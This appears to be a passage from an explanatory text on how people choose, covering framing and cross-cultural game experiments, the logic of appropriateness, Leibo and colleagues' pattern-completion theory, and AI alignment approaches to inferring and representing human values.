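In every game, more than half the participants chose C. Most of the others chose the best reply to a random choice, whether or not it was part of the equilibrium. In Game 4, where C is also the best reply to a random choice, 86% chose it. The comment concludes that the most credible explanation is a mixture of team reasoners and people who think in other ways. Such a mixture fits these results well.

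Game 5 is the hardest for cognitive hierarchy theory to explain. A player earns more from E than from C whatever her partner does, so no number of steps of self-interested reasoning could lead her to C. Yet 54% of players chose C, and about 80% of them expected their partners to choose it too. They may have been reasoning as a team, but someone who cares about the pair's total earnings and expects her partner to choose C would also choose C.

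Other critics suggested that people treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do. If Ines assumes that her friend will choose whatever she chooses, she will go to High, and in all five games she will choose C. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, accept that this could explain their results, but reply that it fails in simple games where the best plan requires players to do different things. In the dropped-call case, Ines would expect a busy line if she rang back and silence if she waited. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, consider another individual explanation, in which each player chooses as if the other could foresee her choice and would make the best reply to it. On this account, Ines would go to High because she expects her friend to follow her there.

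In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in games where players do well if they choose the same label from a list. Suppose the list contains three beach resorts and an inland city. People who simply pick a favourite will mostly choose a resort, and people guessing what others picked will also name a resort. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people trying to match a partner should build on those guesses and choose a resort too. Team reasoners would instead look for a rule that works well if both players follow it, such as "choose the odd one out", and would pick the city.

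Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They also asked participants how they had made their choices, and concluded that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision.

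## Reading the situation and acting as it requires

Before Ines can ask what "we" should do, she has to see the lunch as a problem for her and her friend together. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen thought that people often act this way, first working out what kind of situation they are in and then doing what suits it. Researchers have tested the idea by changing what people take a choice to be while keeping its payoffs the same.

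### One game with two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known of these experiments in 2004. American students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Half were told it was called the Community Game and half the Wall Street Game. About two-thirds of the first group cooperated, and about a third of the second. Beforehand, people who knew the students had named some as likely cooperators and others as likely defectors, but the likely defectors cooperated about as often as the likely cooperators. A second experiment, in which instructors made predictions about Israeli pilots, gave similar results. In both experiments, the name of the game affected cooperation far more than the predictors had expected.

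Only 48 students took part in the American experiment, and later results are weaker. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on labels. People cooperated more under the friendlier description in eight of them and less in three, but the list marks only two of the differences as statistically significant. No experiment that compared a label with a neutral description found a significant effect. The paper also describes a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich, who played a game much like Fehr and Gächter's joint project. Over ten rounds, people contributed more under the Community label than under the Wall Street one, but the label made no clear difference when they played only once.

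Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, asked whether a label changes what people want or what they expect of others. In their experiment with 448 participants, cooperation was 18.5 percentage points higher when the game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. The gap vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in these versions too.

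With a small change to the traders' payoffs, a label could affect choices through expectations alone. Suppose a trader gets 3 from an honest exchange, 1 if both cheat and 0 if only her partner cheats. Cheating an honest partner is worth only 2 to her because she would feel bad about it. If q is the probability that her partner is honest, honesty is worth 3q and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. She should be honest when q is above ½. A friendly name for the game that raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 will change her choice without changing her preferences. If she can see that her partner has already sent the goods, she gets 3 by being honest and 2 by cheating, whatever the game is called.

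Expected utility theory can therefore accommodate the labels, since only a belief has changed, but it takes that belief as given. To get from "Wall Street" to a lower q, a player has to think about how people behave on Wall Street and guess that her partner is thinking of it too. The name works as a shared signal, much like a traffic light, and it can raise or lower contributions. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which people contributed more under the Wall Street label, and this difference also disappeared once the researchers took account of players' beliefs.

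Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, found that labels made little difference in dictator games, where the dictator has no one else's move to predict. Words can still matter in these games if they describe the action itself, as "steal" and "donate" did in Capraro and Vanzo's experiment. People also often supply a label of their own. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* finds that what a joint project reminds people of affects their contributions in similar ways to the name experimenters give it.

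### Reminding bankers of their work

A person's own role can be part of the situation too. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal drew on the economic theory of identity to test this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Half the employees answered seven questions about their jobs, and the others answered questions about things like watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss.

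The employees who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is about what honest people would report. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%. If nobody cheated to their own disadvantage, this group misreported about 16% of the tosses they had lost. Similar questions had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries. Reminding other bank employees of their work didn't change their predictions of what their colleagues would report. So if the effect was real, it probably came from what the bankers wanted or thought fitting, and not from what they expected others to do.

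Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the task with 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia Pacific for *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019). They found some dishonesty, but no significant increase among the bankers they had reminded of work. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), only two of the 27 financial institutions the team approached took part, both commercial banks. Both teams acknowledged that banks with something to hide may have declined to take part.

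The original difference was only 6.6 percentage points among 128 people, so much of it could easily be due to chance, though the first bank may have had a bad culture that the later ones did not. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, also argued that the original data can be interpreted differently. The experiment is now weak evidence that reminding people of a role changes how honest they are.

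### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

If people interpret an unfamiliar game through familiar situations, they should play it differently where daily life is different. In the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large team tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible. Students in rich countries usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders often refuse less than 20%.

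Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually with at least a day's wage at stake. Mean offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake. The table gives five examples.

| Society | Mean offer | Local practice |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Households do little work with people outside the family |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | Hunters share meat under pressure and sometimes try to avoid it |
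| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | Accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | Hunters hand over their catch for the whole camp to share |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | Large crews hunt whales and divide them by detailed rules |

Responders also varied. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21 offers, though most were low. Some of the Au turned down offers of more than half the money, which makes sense if they treated it as a gift they would have to repay. Orma players in Kenya called a joint-project game the harambee game, after the local custom of collecting money for things like schools.

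Mean offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more by working with people outside their families. These two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in mean offers. Differences in wealth, age or sex explained little. Henrich and his colleagues suggested that players had looked for a situation in daily life that the game resembled, and followed the norms for that situation.

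The remark about harambee is the most direct evidence for this explanation, because the players named the situation themselves. The offers would look much the same if people in different societies had different tastes for fairness. The statistics also rest on only 15 societies, which the researchers ranked for market integration by their own judgement in this first round.

A second round, published in 2010, measured market integration by the share of their food that people bought. Offers again rose with market integration and were also higher among people who belonged to a world religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers.

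Critics doubted that these were differences between cultures. In 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported that contributions to a joint project varied about as much between 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, as between the societies in Henrich's research. They thought local conditions such as village size explained more than culture did. In 2023 Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco dealt with part of this problem by comparing people within the same villages in Greenland. Those who took part in markets broke rules less often at the expense of strangers, while those outside the market economy treated fellow villagers better than outsiders. This supports the link with markets, but people chose how to earn their living, so markets may not have caused the difference.

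### The logic of appropriateness

March and Olsen had already described this way of choosing in *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989). They contrasted a logic of consequences, in which a person compares what would follow from each option, with a logic of appropriateness, in which she asks what someone like her does in a situation like this. A tax inspector who opens a file and finds that it is her neighbour's may pass it to a colleague because that is what inspectors do with the files of people they know. She doesn't need to put a number on the value of impartiality or estimate her chances of getting caught if she handled the file herself.

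Someone who follows the logic of appropriateness still has to decide whether a neighbour counts as someone she knows, and which role comes first if the neighbour is also in trouble and asks for her help. Behaviour that is appropriate in this sense may also be wicked, since torturers have roles and rules too.

March and Olsen accepted that most actions involve both logics and suggested several ways of combining them. For instance, people may follow whichever logic is clearer, or they may let their role decide the main question and work out the details by calculation. The Swedish political scientist Kjell Goldmann complained in 2005 that this makes it hard to tell when people are following either logic. People follow rules because of the consequences, and they consider consequences because their roles require it. A finance minister, for example, would be behaving inappropriately if he or she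 ignored the effects of a tax.

### Alice and the apple

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, turned March and Olsen's idea into a formal theory in March 2026. They model a person as a system built around something like a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue other texts. They call what it does predictive pattern completion. Their example is a woman called Alice, who decides what to do in these steps:

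1. She observes her surroundings. A sentence in her "global workspace", a kind of mental notepad, records that there is an apple and a banana on the table in front of her.
2. The system searches her memory for whatever is most relevant to this and adds it to the notepad. In this case it adds that she is hungry and that she likes apples.
3. The system puts a question to itself, such as what Alice will do next.
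4. The network continues the text. The likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, so that becomes her action.
5. The whole episode goes into her memory.

In symbols, let o be the observation and z₁ to zₖ₋₁ the notes so far. When the system asks itself a further question, the answer becomes the next note:

zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)).

Here φₖ combines the notes with the question, and p is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The sign ~ means that the system draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities. It produces the action from the finished notes in the same way. The procedure does not use a utility function.

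Changing the notes changes what Alice does. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden should have a stronger effect, and she will recall that rule whenever apples come up. If she first considers how long it is until her next meal and remembers that there is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing. She doesn't need a memory to stop her from eating a plate, because the network has already learned that people don't eat plates.

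Leibo and colleagues use the same distinction for norms. Explicit norms, such as laws, are rules that a person can put into words and has to call to mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are part of the network itself, and people follow them without thinking. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. A behaviour counts as normative when a large group has a settled pattern of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative.

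Their account of disapproval differs from that of equilibrium theorists. A fine for empty boxes changes a trader's payoffs, but a sanction in this theory conveys information. If you tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

### Calculation as a learned practice

The questions that the system asks itself make up what Leibo and colleagues call a decision logic. They describe two.

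| Rationality | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| What are my options? | What kind of situation is this? |
| What would follow from each of them? | What kind of person am I? |
| Which has the highest expected value? | What does a person like me do in a situation like this? |

They do not think people literally talk to themselves this way. The questions describe what information a person uses and in what order. People learn both logics and when to use each.

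Leibo and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is itself a norm, which some communities teach and enforce. Journals reject economists' papers that violate the axioms, and a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. Elsewhere, experts can do skilled work without following this norm. Leibo and colleagues cite 2021 research on Hadza bow makers, who made excellent bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs. Many explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

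Some of the evidence on economics students also fits. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that about 60% of economics students defected in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 39% of other students. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. And if the students did learn to defect from their courses, the courses may have taught them self-interest, which is not part of expected utility theory.

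Even if everyone who uses expected utility theory learned it from a teacher who marked down mistakes, this would not tell us whether its axioms are correct, just as the way children learn arithmetic does not tell us whether arithmetic is correct. The candidate with circular preferences will lose $60 to the dean even if everyone she knows approves of them. Leibo and colleagues describe their view of rationality as descriptive, and it is a plausible description of how people come to calculate, but it does not address whether they ought to.

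### What could count against the theory?

If Alice eats the banana, a modeller can explain it by adding Bob's request to her memory. If she eats the apple instead, the modeller can add that she forgets her promises. Hodgson's complaint about utility theory applies at least as strongly here, because the theory's axioms rule out some patterns of choice, while a network can learn to continue a text in any way.

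The theory is easier to test if researchers fix the network and the memories before anyone chooses. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. They were about as accurate for experiments that had not been published when OpenAI trained the model, which is a better test because a language model's training data probably included descriptions of well-known experiments such as the Wall Street Game. The result suggests that ordinary text contains a lot of information about how people respond to situations. It does not show that people arrive at their responses by completing patterns, because a model can predict responses accurately without using the process that produces them in people.

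Leibo and colleagues rely on other people's data rather than new experiments for the facts they want to explain, such as that norms vary with context and can change quickly. For example, they cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a minority of about 25% was enough to change a whole group's convention. They conjecture that a population of pattern completers would keep its norms and that newcomers would adopt them. Their claims that pattern completion causes all these facts and that people learn rationality as a norm rest on argument.

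Leibo and colleagues also cite neuroscience findings that a language model's internal activity can predict much of the activity in the brain's language areas while people read or listen. But this is evidence about understanding language, and choosing may be different. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking. Leibo and colleagues can answer that the sentences in their model stand for activity all over the brain, including vision and movement, but then findings about the language areas support the theory less directly.

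Leibo and colleagues claim that people usually follow implicit norms when these conflict with explicit ones, and that only repetition, not reasoning, changes implicit norms. But a German driver who rents a car in Britain keeps left from the first junction because she tells herself to, despite decades of practice driving on the right. If she slips when she is tired or talking, that supports the theory's other claim, that following explicit rules takes attention and following implicit ones doesn't. So the theory seems right that people keep following implicit norms when distracted, but it seems to overstate how often those norms override explicit ones.

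### One mechanism and billions of numbers

Leibo and colleagues argue that we should prefer their theory because it is simpler. Rational choice theorists need a mechanism that maximises utility and a separate utility function for each situation, whereas pattern completion is a single mechanism that can also imitate a maximiser.

Leibo and colleagues' theory is simple only if we count mechanisms. A modern language model contains billions of numbers, while Krupka and Weber predicted dictators' choices with two weights and a set of ratings. Leibo and colleagues could reply that training on text has already fixed those billions of numbers, so nobody adjusts them to fit the choices in question. This is a good reply, because a theory doesn't become arbitrary by drawing on a large body of facts collected for another purpose. But the modeller still decides which memories to include and which questions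 to use, and small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer. That leaves room to fit the theory to the choices, which is also Leibo and colleagues' complaint about payoffs.

The appeal to simplicity also assumes that both theories explain the same data. Leibo and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that their system could learn to behave like a maximiser. But the same is true of a system that could learn any behaviour at all, so showing that a system can do this doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

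### Hunger, prices and fines

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives work. If the notepad contains the goal of maximising quarterly profits, a network trained on business writing will continue with what profitable firms do. A parent at a day-care centre who learns of a fine might likewise ask what parents do about fines. This account fits what happened in Haifa better than a simple model of prices does, because the parents learned from the fine what kind of arrangement they were in.

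The theory is less helpful for predicting how behavior changes with the size of an incentive. An economist who has estimated how much parents value their time can roughly predict the effects of a 50-shekel fine and a 500-shekel fine. A pattern completer might get both right, but the theory gives no general reason why a larger fine should deter more people. Yet the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave less when giving cost more, even at prices they had probably never seen before.

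Animals also respond to how much effort a reward takes. In the 1970s John Kagel and colleagues let rats press levers for root beer or another sweet drink. When the rats had to press more often for one drink, they generally took less of it and more of the other, though no community had taught them to. Leibo and colleagues deliberately leave open how people acquire a culture, so they can reply that their theory concerns adults who already have one. But in that case culture may build on a sensitivity to effort, and the theory has not removed the need for a drive to get good things and avoid bad ones. Alice's hunger enters the model as a sentence, which leads to eating because in most texts hungry people eat, but a hungry baby wants food without having learned from any text.

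### Breaking norms and criticising them

People who know what is appropriate often do something else, as most of Krupka and Weber's dictators did. Leibo and colleagues can explain this because a person has several identities and memories, which may suggest different continuations. A student may know what a fair person does and also what students do with free money. Leibo and colleagues would need to measure the strength of each pattern to predict which one a person will follow, and these measures might resemble the weights in a utility function.

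Criticism of norms is a harder case. Leibo and colleagues count a thought as rational if it is a likely continuation given the standards of reasoning in a person's community. In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis told his colleagues in Vienna that they were carrying a deadly fever to women in childbirth on their unwashed hands. Most rejected the idea. Under this definition, he was reasoning badly by the standards that most of his profession enforced, and he would have become rational only when others accepted his view.

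Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. Communities have more than one standard, and scientists in particular have a norm of settling disputes by evidence from the physical world. Semmelweis could appeal to this norm, because far fewer women died after he made the doctors wash their hands. Reformers often turn one of a society's norms against another, as campaigners against slavery did when they appealed to the belief that all people are equal before God. But it seems true that something on the doctors' hands was killing the women before any community had a norm that favoured saying so.

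Predicting what one will do also differs from deciding what to do. Suppose Alice has kept quiet at every meeting for ten years while her manager took credit for other people's work. Everything she remembers would lead her to predict that she will keep quiet today. She may notice this, be ashamed of it, and speak up. Leibo and colleagues could say that she has started to see herself as someone who has had enough, and now completes that pattern instead. That may describe what happens in her head. But if a colleague asked why she spoke, she would talk about what the manager had done, and say little about what people like her do.

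## Models that record why people choose

An observer who had only the minutes of Alice's meetings would see that she said nothing for ten years and then objected once. They couldn't tell whether she didn't mind what her manager did until that day, or had always minded and been afraid to speak. Anyone who tries to serve people by watching what they do has this problem, including the designers of AI systems. Some researchers have tried to draw better inferences from behaviour, while others have tried to record people's reasons and norms as well.

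### Working back from choices to preferences

The usual method assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when one option is much better. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, because the formula resembles one that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used for the energy of particles. The probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + …],

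with one term in the brackets for each option. The number λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. If it is 0, she chooses at random.

Suppose Ines is choosing between the hills, with a utility of 1, and the cinema, with a utility of 0.6, and her λ is 5. She goes to the hills with probability exp(5)/[exp(5) + exp(3)] = 148.4/168.5, or about 88%. Krupka and Weber use the same formula to predict what dictators choose.

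An observer who sees Ines choose the hills 88% of the time can infer that λ multiplied by the difference in utility is about 2. The difference could be 0.4 with a λ of 5, or 0.2 with a λ of 10. This ambiguity is harmless because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But the difference could also be −0.4 with a λ of −5, which would mean that Ines prefers the cinema but usually chooses the hills.

The formula also treats mistakes as random. A smoker who wants to stop but lights up nearly every evening keeps making the same mistake, so an observer using the formula would conclude that he prefers smoking. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, into the model and inferred them along with the preferences. This requires a researcher to decide what counts as a weakness.

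Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never settle that question. They split a person into what she wants and a "planner", the procedure that turns her wants into actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. Even if an observer could predict Ines's Saturdays perfectly, he could explain them in all these ways:

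- She prefers the hills and usually does what she prefers.
- She prefers the cinema and usually does the opposite of what she prefers.
- She has no preferences, and this is just how she behaves.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably wouldn't tell us which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a set of wants. The second explanation is hardly longer than the first, because it only reverses both the wants and the planner. The last two are probably shorter than the true one, since a realistic account of Ines would have to list her biases. Unlike the basic result, these claims depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the argument for them is only partly formal.

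Whatever someone does on Ines's behalf, there is some set of wants, consistent with everything she has done, under which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. Ruling out those wants requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot be derived from observation. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

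None of this is a reason to suspect that Ines secretly hates the hills. The difficulty is much like Broome's with redescription, where we had to judge which preferences were reasonable before we could call any of them inconsistent. Asking Ines doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted might also say the opposite of what she thought. Every model that records people's reasons depends on the sensible assumptions that people mostly mean what they say and know something about their own motives.

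### What a ranking leaves out

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, has mostly used preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

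They also classed 66% of the papers as having a thin conception of values and only 3% as having a thick one, meaning one that describes values in their social setting. But their annotators agreed on this only 52.8% of the time, so we can learn little from these two figures. The annotators agreed about 85% of the time on preferences and utility maximisation. The sample may still exaggerate the field's reliance on both, because the reviewers started from papers that cited four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback.

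Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make three objections to preference models, one of which is that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their choices. Someone who puts her career before her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. A social media company may record a user's desire for connection as time spent on the site, even if he spends that time scrolling compulsively and wishes he could stop.

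Economists have tried to improve the data by excluding choices made in error or under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first identify those choices, and that a ranking of options provides no way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports their argument.

They also object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above removing abusive posts because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way because it thinks abuse drives people out of the debate. The two groups could argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds, but a preference model represents them as if they merely had different tastes. It also represents the rejection of slavery as a change in what people happened to prefer.

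The remaining complaint is that preference models turn social meanings into private utilities. When an audience claps, a modeller can say that people enjoy clapping or expect to gain from it. Neither explanation includes the custom that lets people show appreciation by clapping. This seems the weakest of the three complaints. Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can technically represent social behaviour, and Krupka and Weber's ratings captured enough of the social meaning of taking money to predict how dictators would behave.

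AI companies often describe the values they want in ordinary language instead. Edelman and colleagues think this has a different fault, because the text can include almost anything and doesn't determine how its parts fit together. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

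### Deciding what counts as a value

What Edelman and colleagues propose are "thick models of value". These restrict what can count as a value or a norm without specifying which ones people should hold, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- Subject or format. A designer could count only criteria that people see as part of living well. Being a good friend would then be a value, while getting rich would not if it was only a means to something else.
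- Connection to a practice. A rule could count as a group's norm only if its members accept it, if it helps them cooperate, or if it came from a legitimate process. This excludes passing fashions.
- Fitness for a purpose. The philosopher David Velleman suggested that values are considerations that keep proving good for different people in different situations, as honesty does. Social contract theorists ask instead whether people could justify a norm to one another.
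- Improvement. A value could qualify by correcting a mistake in an earlier one or by reconciling two others. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which helps her see when each matters more.

These tests can give different results. The norms of a slave-owning society pass the test of practice, but its members could not justify them to the people they enslaved. A designer who uses both tests has to decide which one takes priority.

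### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried the first and last of these restrictions on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot and said what the chatbot should consider when answering. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

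Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when choosing and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. The idea comes partly from Taylor's account of strong evaluation. When choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper talk, but only the second criterion reflects something you value.

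People rarely describe their values this way, so participants explained theirs in an interview with the language model GPT-4. If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the next question could be what good thing the rule protected. Other questions could be about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 then wrote the criteria on a "values card", which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants reached this stage.

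Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value made the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what had been important about it or by balancing it with something else. If most of those asked agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants agreed, for instance, that it was wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

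To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. If one person thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first person's vote also helps D. They hoped this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. Sixty participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and they described "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. As votes accumulated, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one value, which came up in just 22% of those sixty conversations.

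Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. Their satisfaction matters if the graph is to guide a system that many people use, but it doesn't show that the graph is right about wisdom. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look plausible, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Researchers could check this by writing an equally persuasive story about the opposite change and seeing whether people agreed with that too.

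Participants endorsed values from other people's questions about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply in new situations. It could also mean that GPT-4 worded the cards so agreeably that they suited almost anything.

They also left training a model on the graph to later work, and they didn't test whether a person's card predicts what she does.

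### Learning rules by watching

Interviews don't help when nobody has the time or ability to explain a rule. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that work out a group's rules by watching its members. The agents live in an orchard beside a river. They are rewarded for eating apples, which grow back more slowly when the trees are nearly bare or the river is dirty. Possible rules include not taking apples from someone else's land, cleaning the river if that is your job, and paying the cleaner.

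A newcomer assumes that the others share some rules while each pursues its own interests. It then looks for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. Suppose it sees a neighbour pass some apples on another agent's land. It thinks there is a 20% chance of this if no rule forbids taking them and a 90% chance if one does, and it starts out 10% confident that there is such a rule. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence becomes

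(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09/0.27,

or about 33%. If it sees the same thing three more times, its confidence rises to about 98%. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, the probabilities of the different actions come from the Boltzmann formula, and the newcomer considers 68 possible rules.

The newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps it had learned about four of the five on average, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions of steps. But for every real rule it learned, it also came to believe in about two false ones. Some were slightly different versions of a real rule. Others came from coincidences, such as a rule against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, which nobody had broken because the river never got that dirty. The newcomer also doubted the real rule that farmers must pay the cleaner,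 because farmers had to chase the cleaner and often failed to pay.

When older agents died and new ones replaced them, the rule against eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The agents eventually forgot all their positive duties, such as cleaning the river, even when each lived for 600 steps. Only agents with the same job could demonstrate a duty, so a newcomer had few examples to learn from. In another simulation, three agents started with no rules and came to agree on some, many of which were useless.

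These results show how a norm could spread without punishment, but only among agents that already want to follow norms. Oldenburg and Tan reduce an agent's reward when it breaks a rule it believes in, much as Guala and Hindriks lowered the herder's payoff. They acknowledge that they explain how agents learn the rules, not why agents care about them. Edelman and colleagues count the simulation as a step towards thick models, but its agents still maximise a reward that includes a norm term. The agents also never learn what a rule is for. An agent that knows it must clean the river, but not that clean water helps the apples grow, can't tell when skipping the job would be sensible.

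### Imagining an agreement

A person who knows the purpose of a rule can ask whether the people it protects would want her to follow it now. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think AI systems should do the same. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they were rational and had unlimited time and information. Since nobody has those, they recommend choosing among methods that need less of both. A system could apply an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, imagine what the people involved would agree to, or bring them together to negotiate.

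To choose between methods, it can estimate how much each person would gain from the arrangement a method leads to, compared with having no agreement. In one version of the theory, it multiplies the gains together and subtracts the cost of using the method. It picks the method m that maximises the expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m),

where each Δu is one person's gain and C(m) is the cost in effort, time or information. The multiplication comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It favours arrangements that leave nobody out, since gains of 3 and 3 give 9 while gains of 6 and 0 give nothing.

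Suppose two flatmates take turns to cook, and one of them starts working nights.

| Method | Gains | Product | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the rota | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Imagine what both would accept | 3 and 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Sit down and negotiate | 3 and 3.2 | 9.6 | 5 | 4.6 |

Imagining an agreement is the best method here. In a week when nobody's hours had changed, keeping to the rota would probably be good enough.

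The formula's result depends on the units used for each flatmate's utility. Nash's own solution doesn't require us to compare one person's utility with another's, because changing one flatmate's unit multiplies every product by the same number and leaves their order the same. Once a cost is subtracted, the choice of unit can change which option comes out best. If we multiplied one flatmate's utilities by ten, which doesn't change her preferences, the products would be 60, 90 and 96, and negotiating would come out best, with 91 after subtracting the cost. So the system needs a common scale for the flatmates' gains and its own costs, and their preferences don't provide one.

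The terms of an agreement also depend on what each person would have without one. A flatmate who could easily move out loses less if the flatmates fail to agree, so she can hold out for better terms. Levine and colleagues rule out coercion and deception, but unequal alternatives can make an agreement unfair without either. They allow that one could replace mutual benefit with a different standard, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The system would then have to judge which objections were reasonable.

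### Who chooses the format?

Choosing a format for values involves a judgement about what matters, although defenders of thick models say that these models don't impose any one view of a good life. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, and the values they found behind such answers included helping the girl to find people with more wisdom and experience. A devout participant might object that she values obedience to God, and that wise elders matter because they teach it. In that case, the interview would have changed her view into one that a secular reader finds easier to accept.

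Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that people whose first answers sounded ideological were no less likely to say their cards expressed what they cared about. This is a reasonable defence of the interview, though an average may obscure the people it served badly. The objection also doesn't support preference models, which have a format of their own. Edelman and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a person to compare every pair of possible outcomes, so a researcher needs some idea of what people value to decide which comparisons to ask about.

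It is too early to say whether the new formats work better in practice. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Many of the uses they propose, such as AI agents that negotiate contracts based on shared values, don't exist yet.

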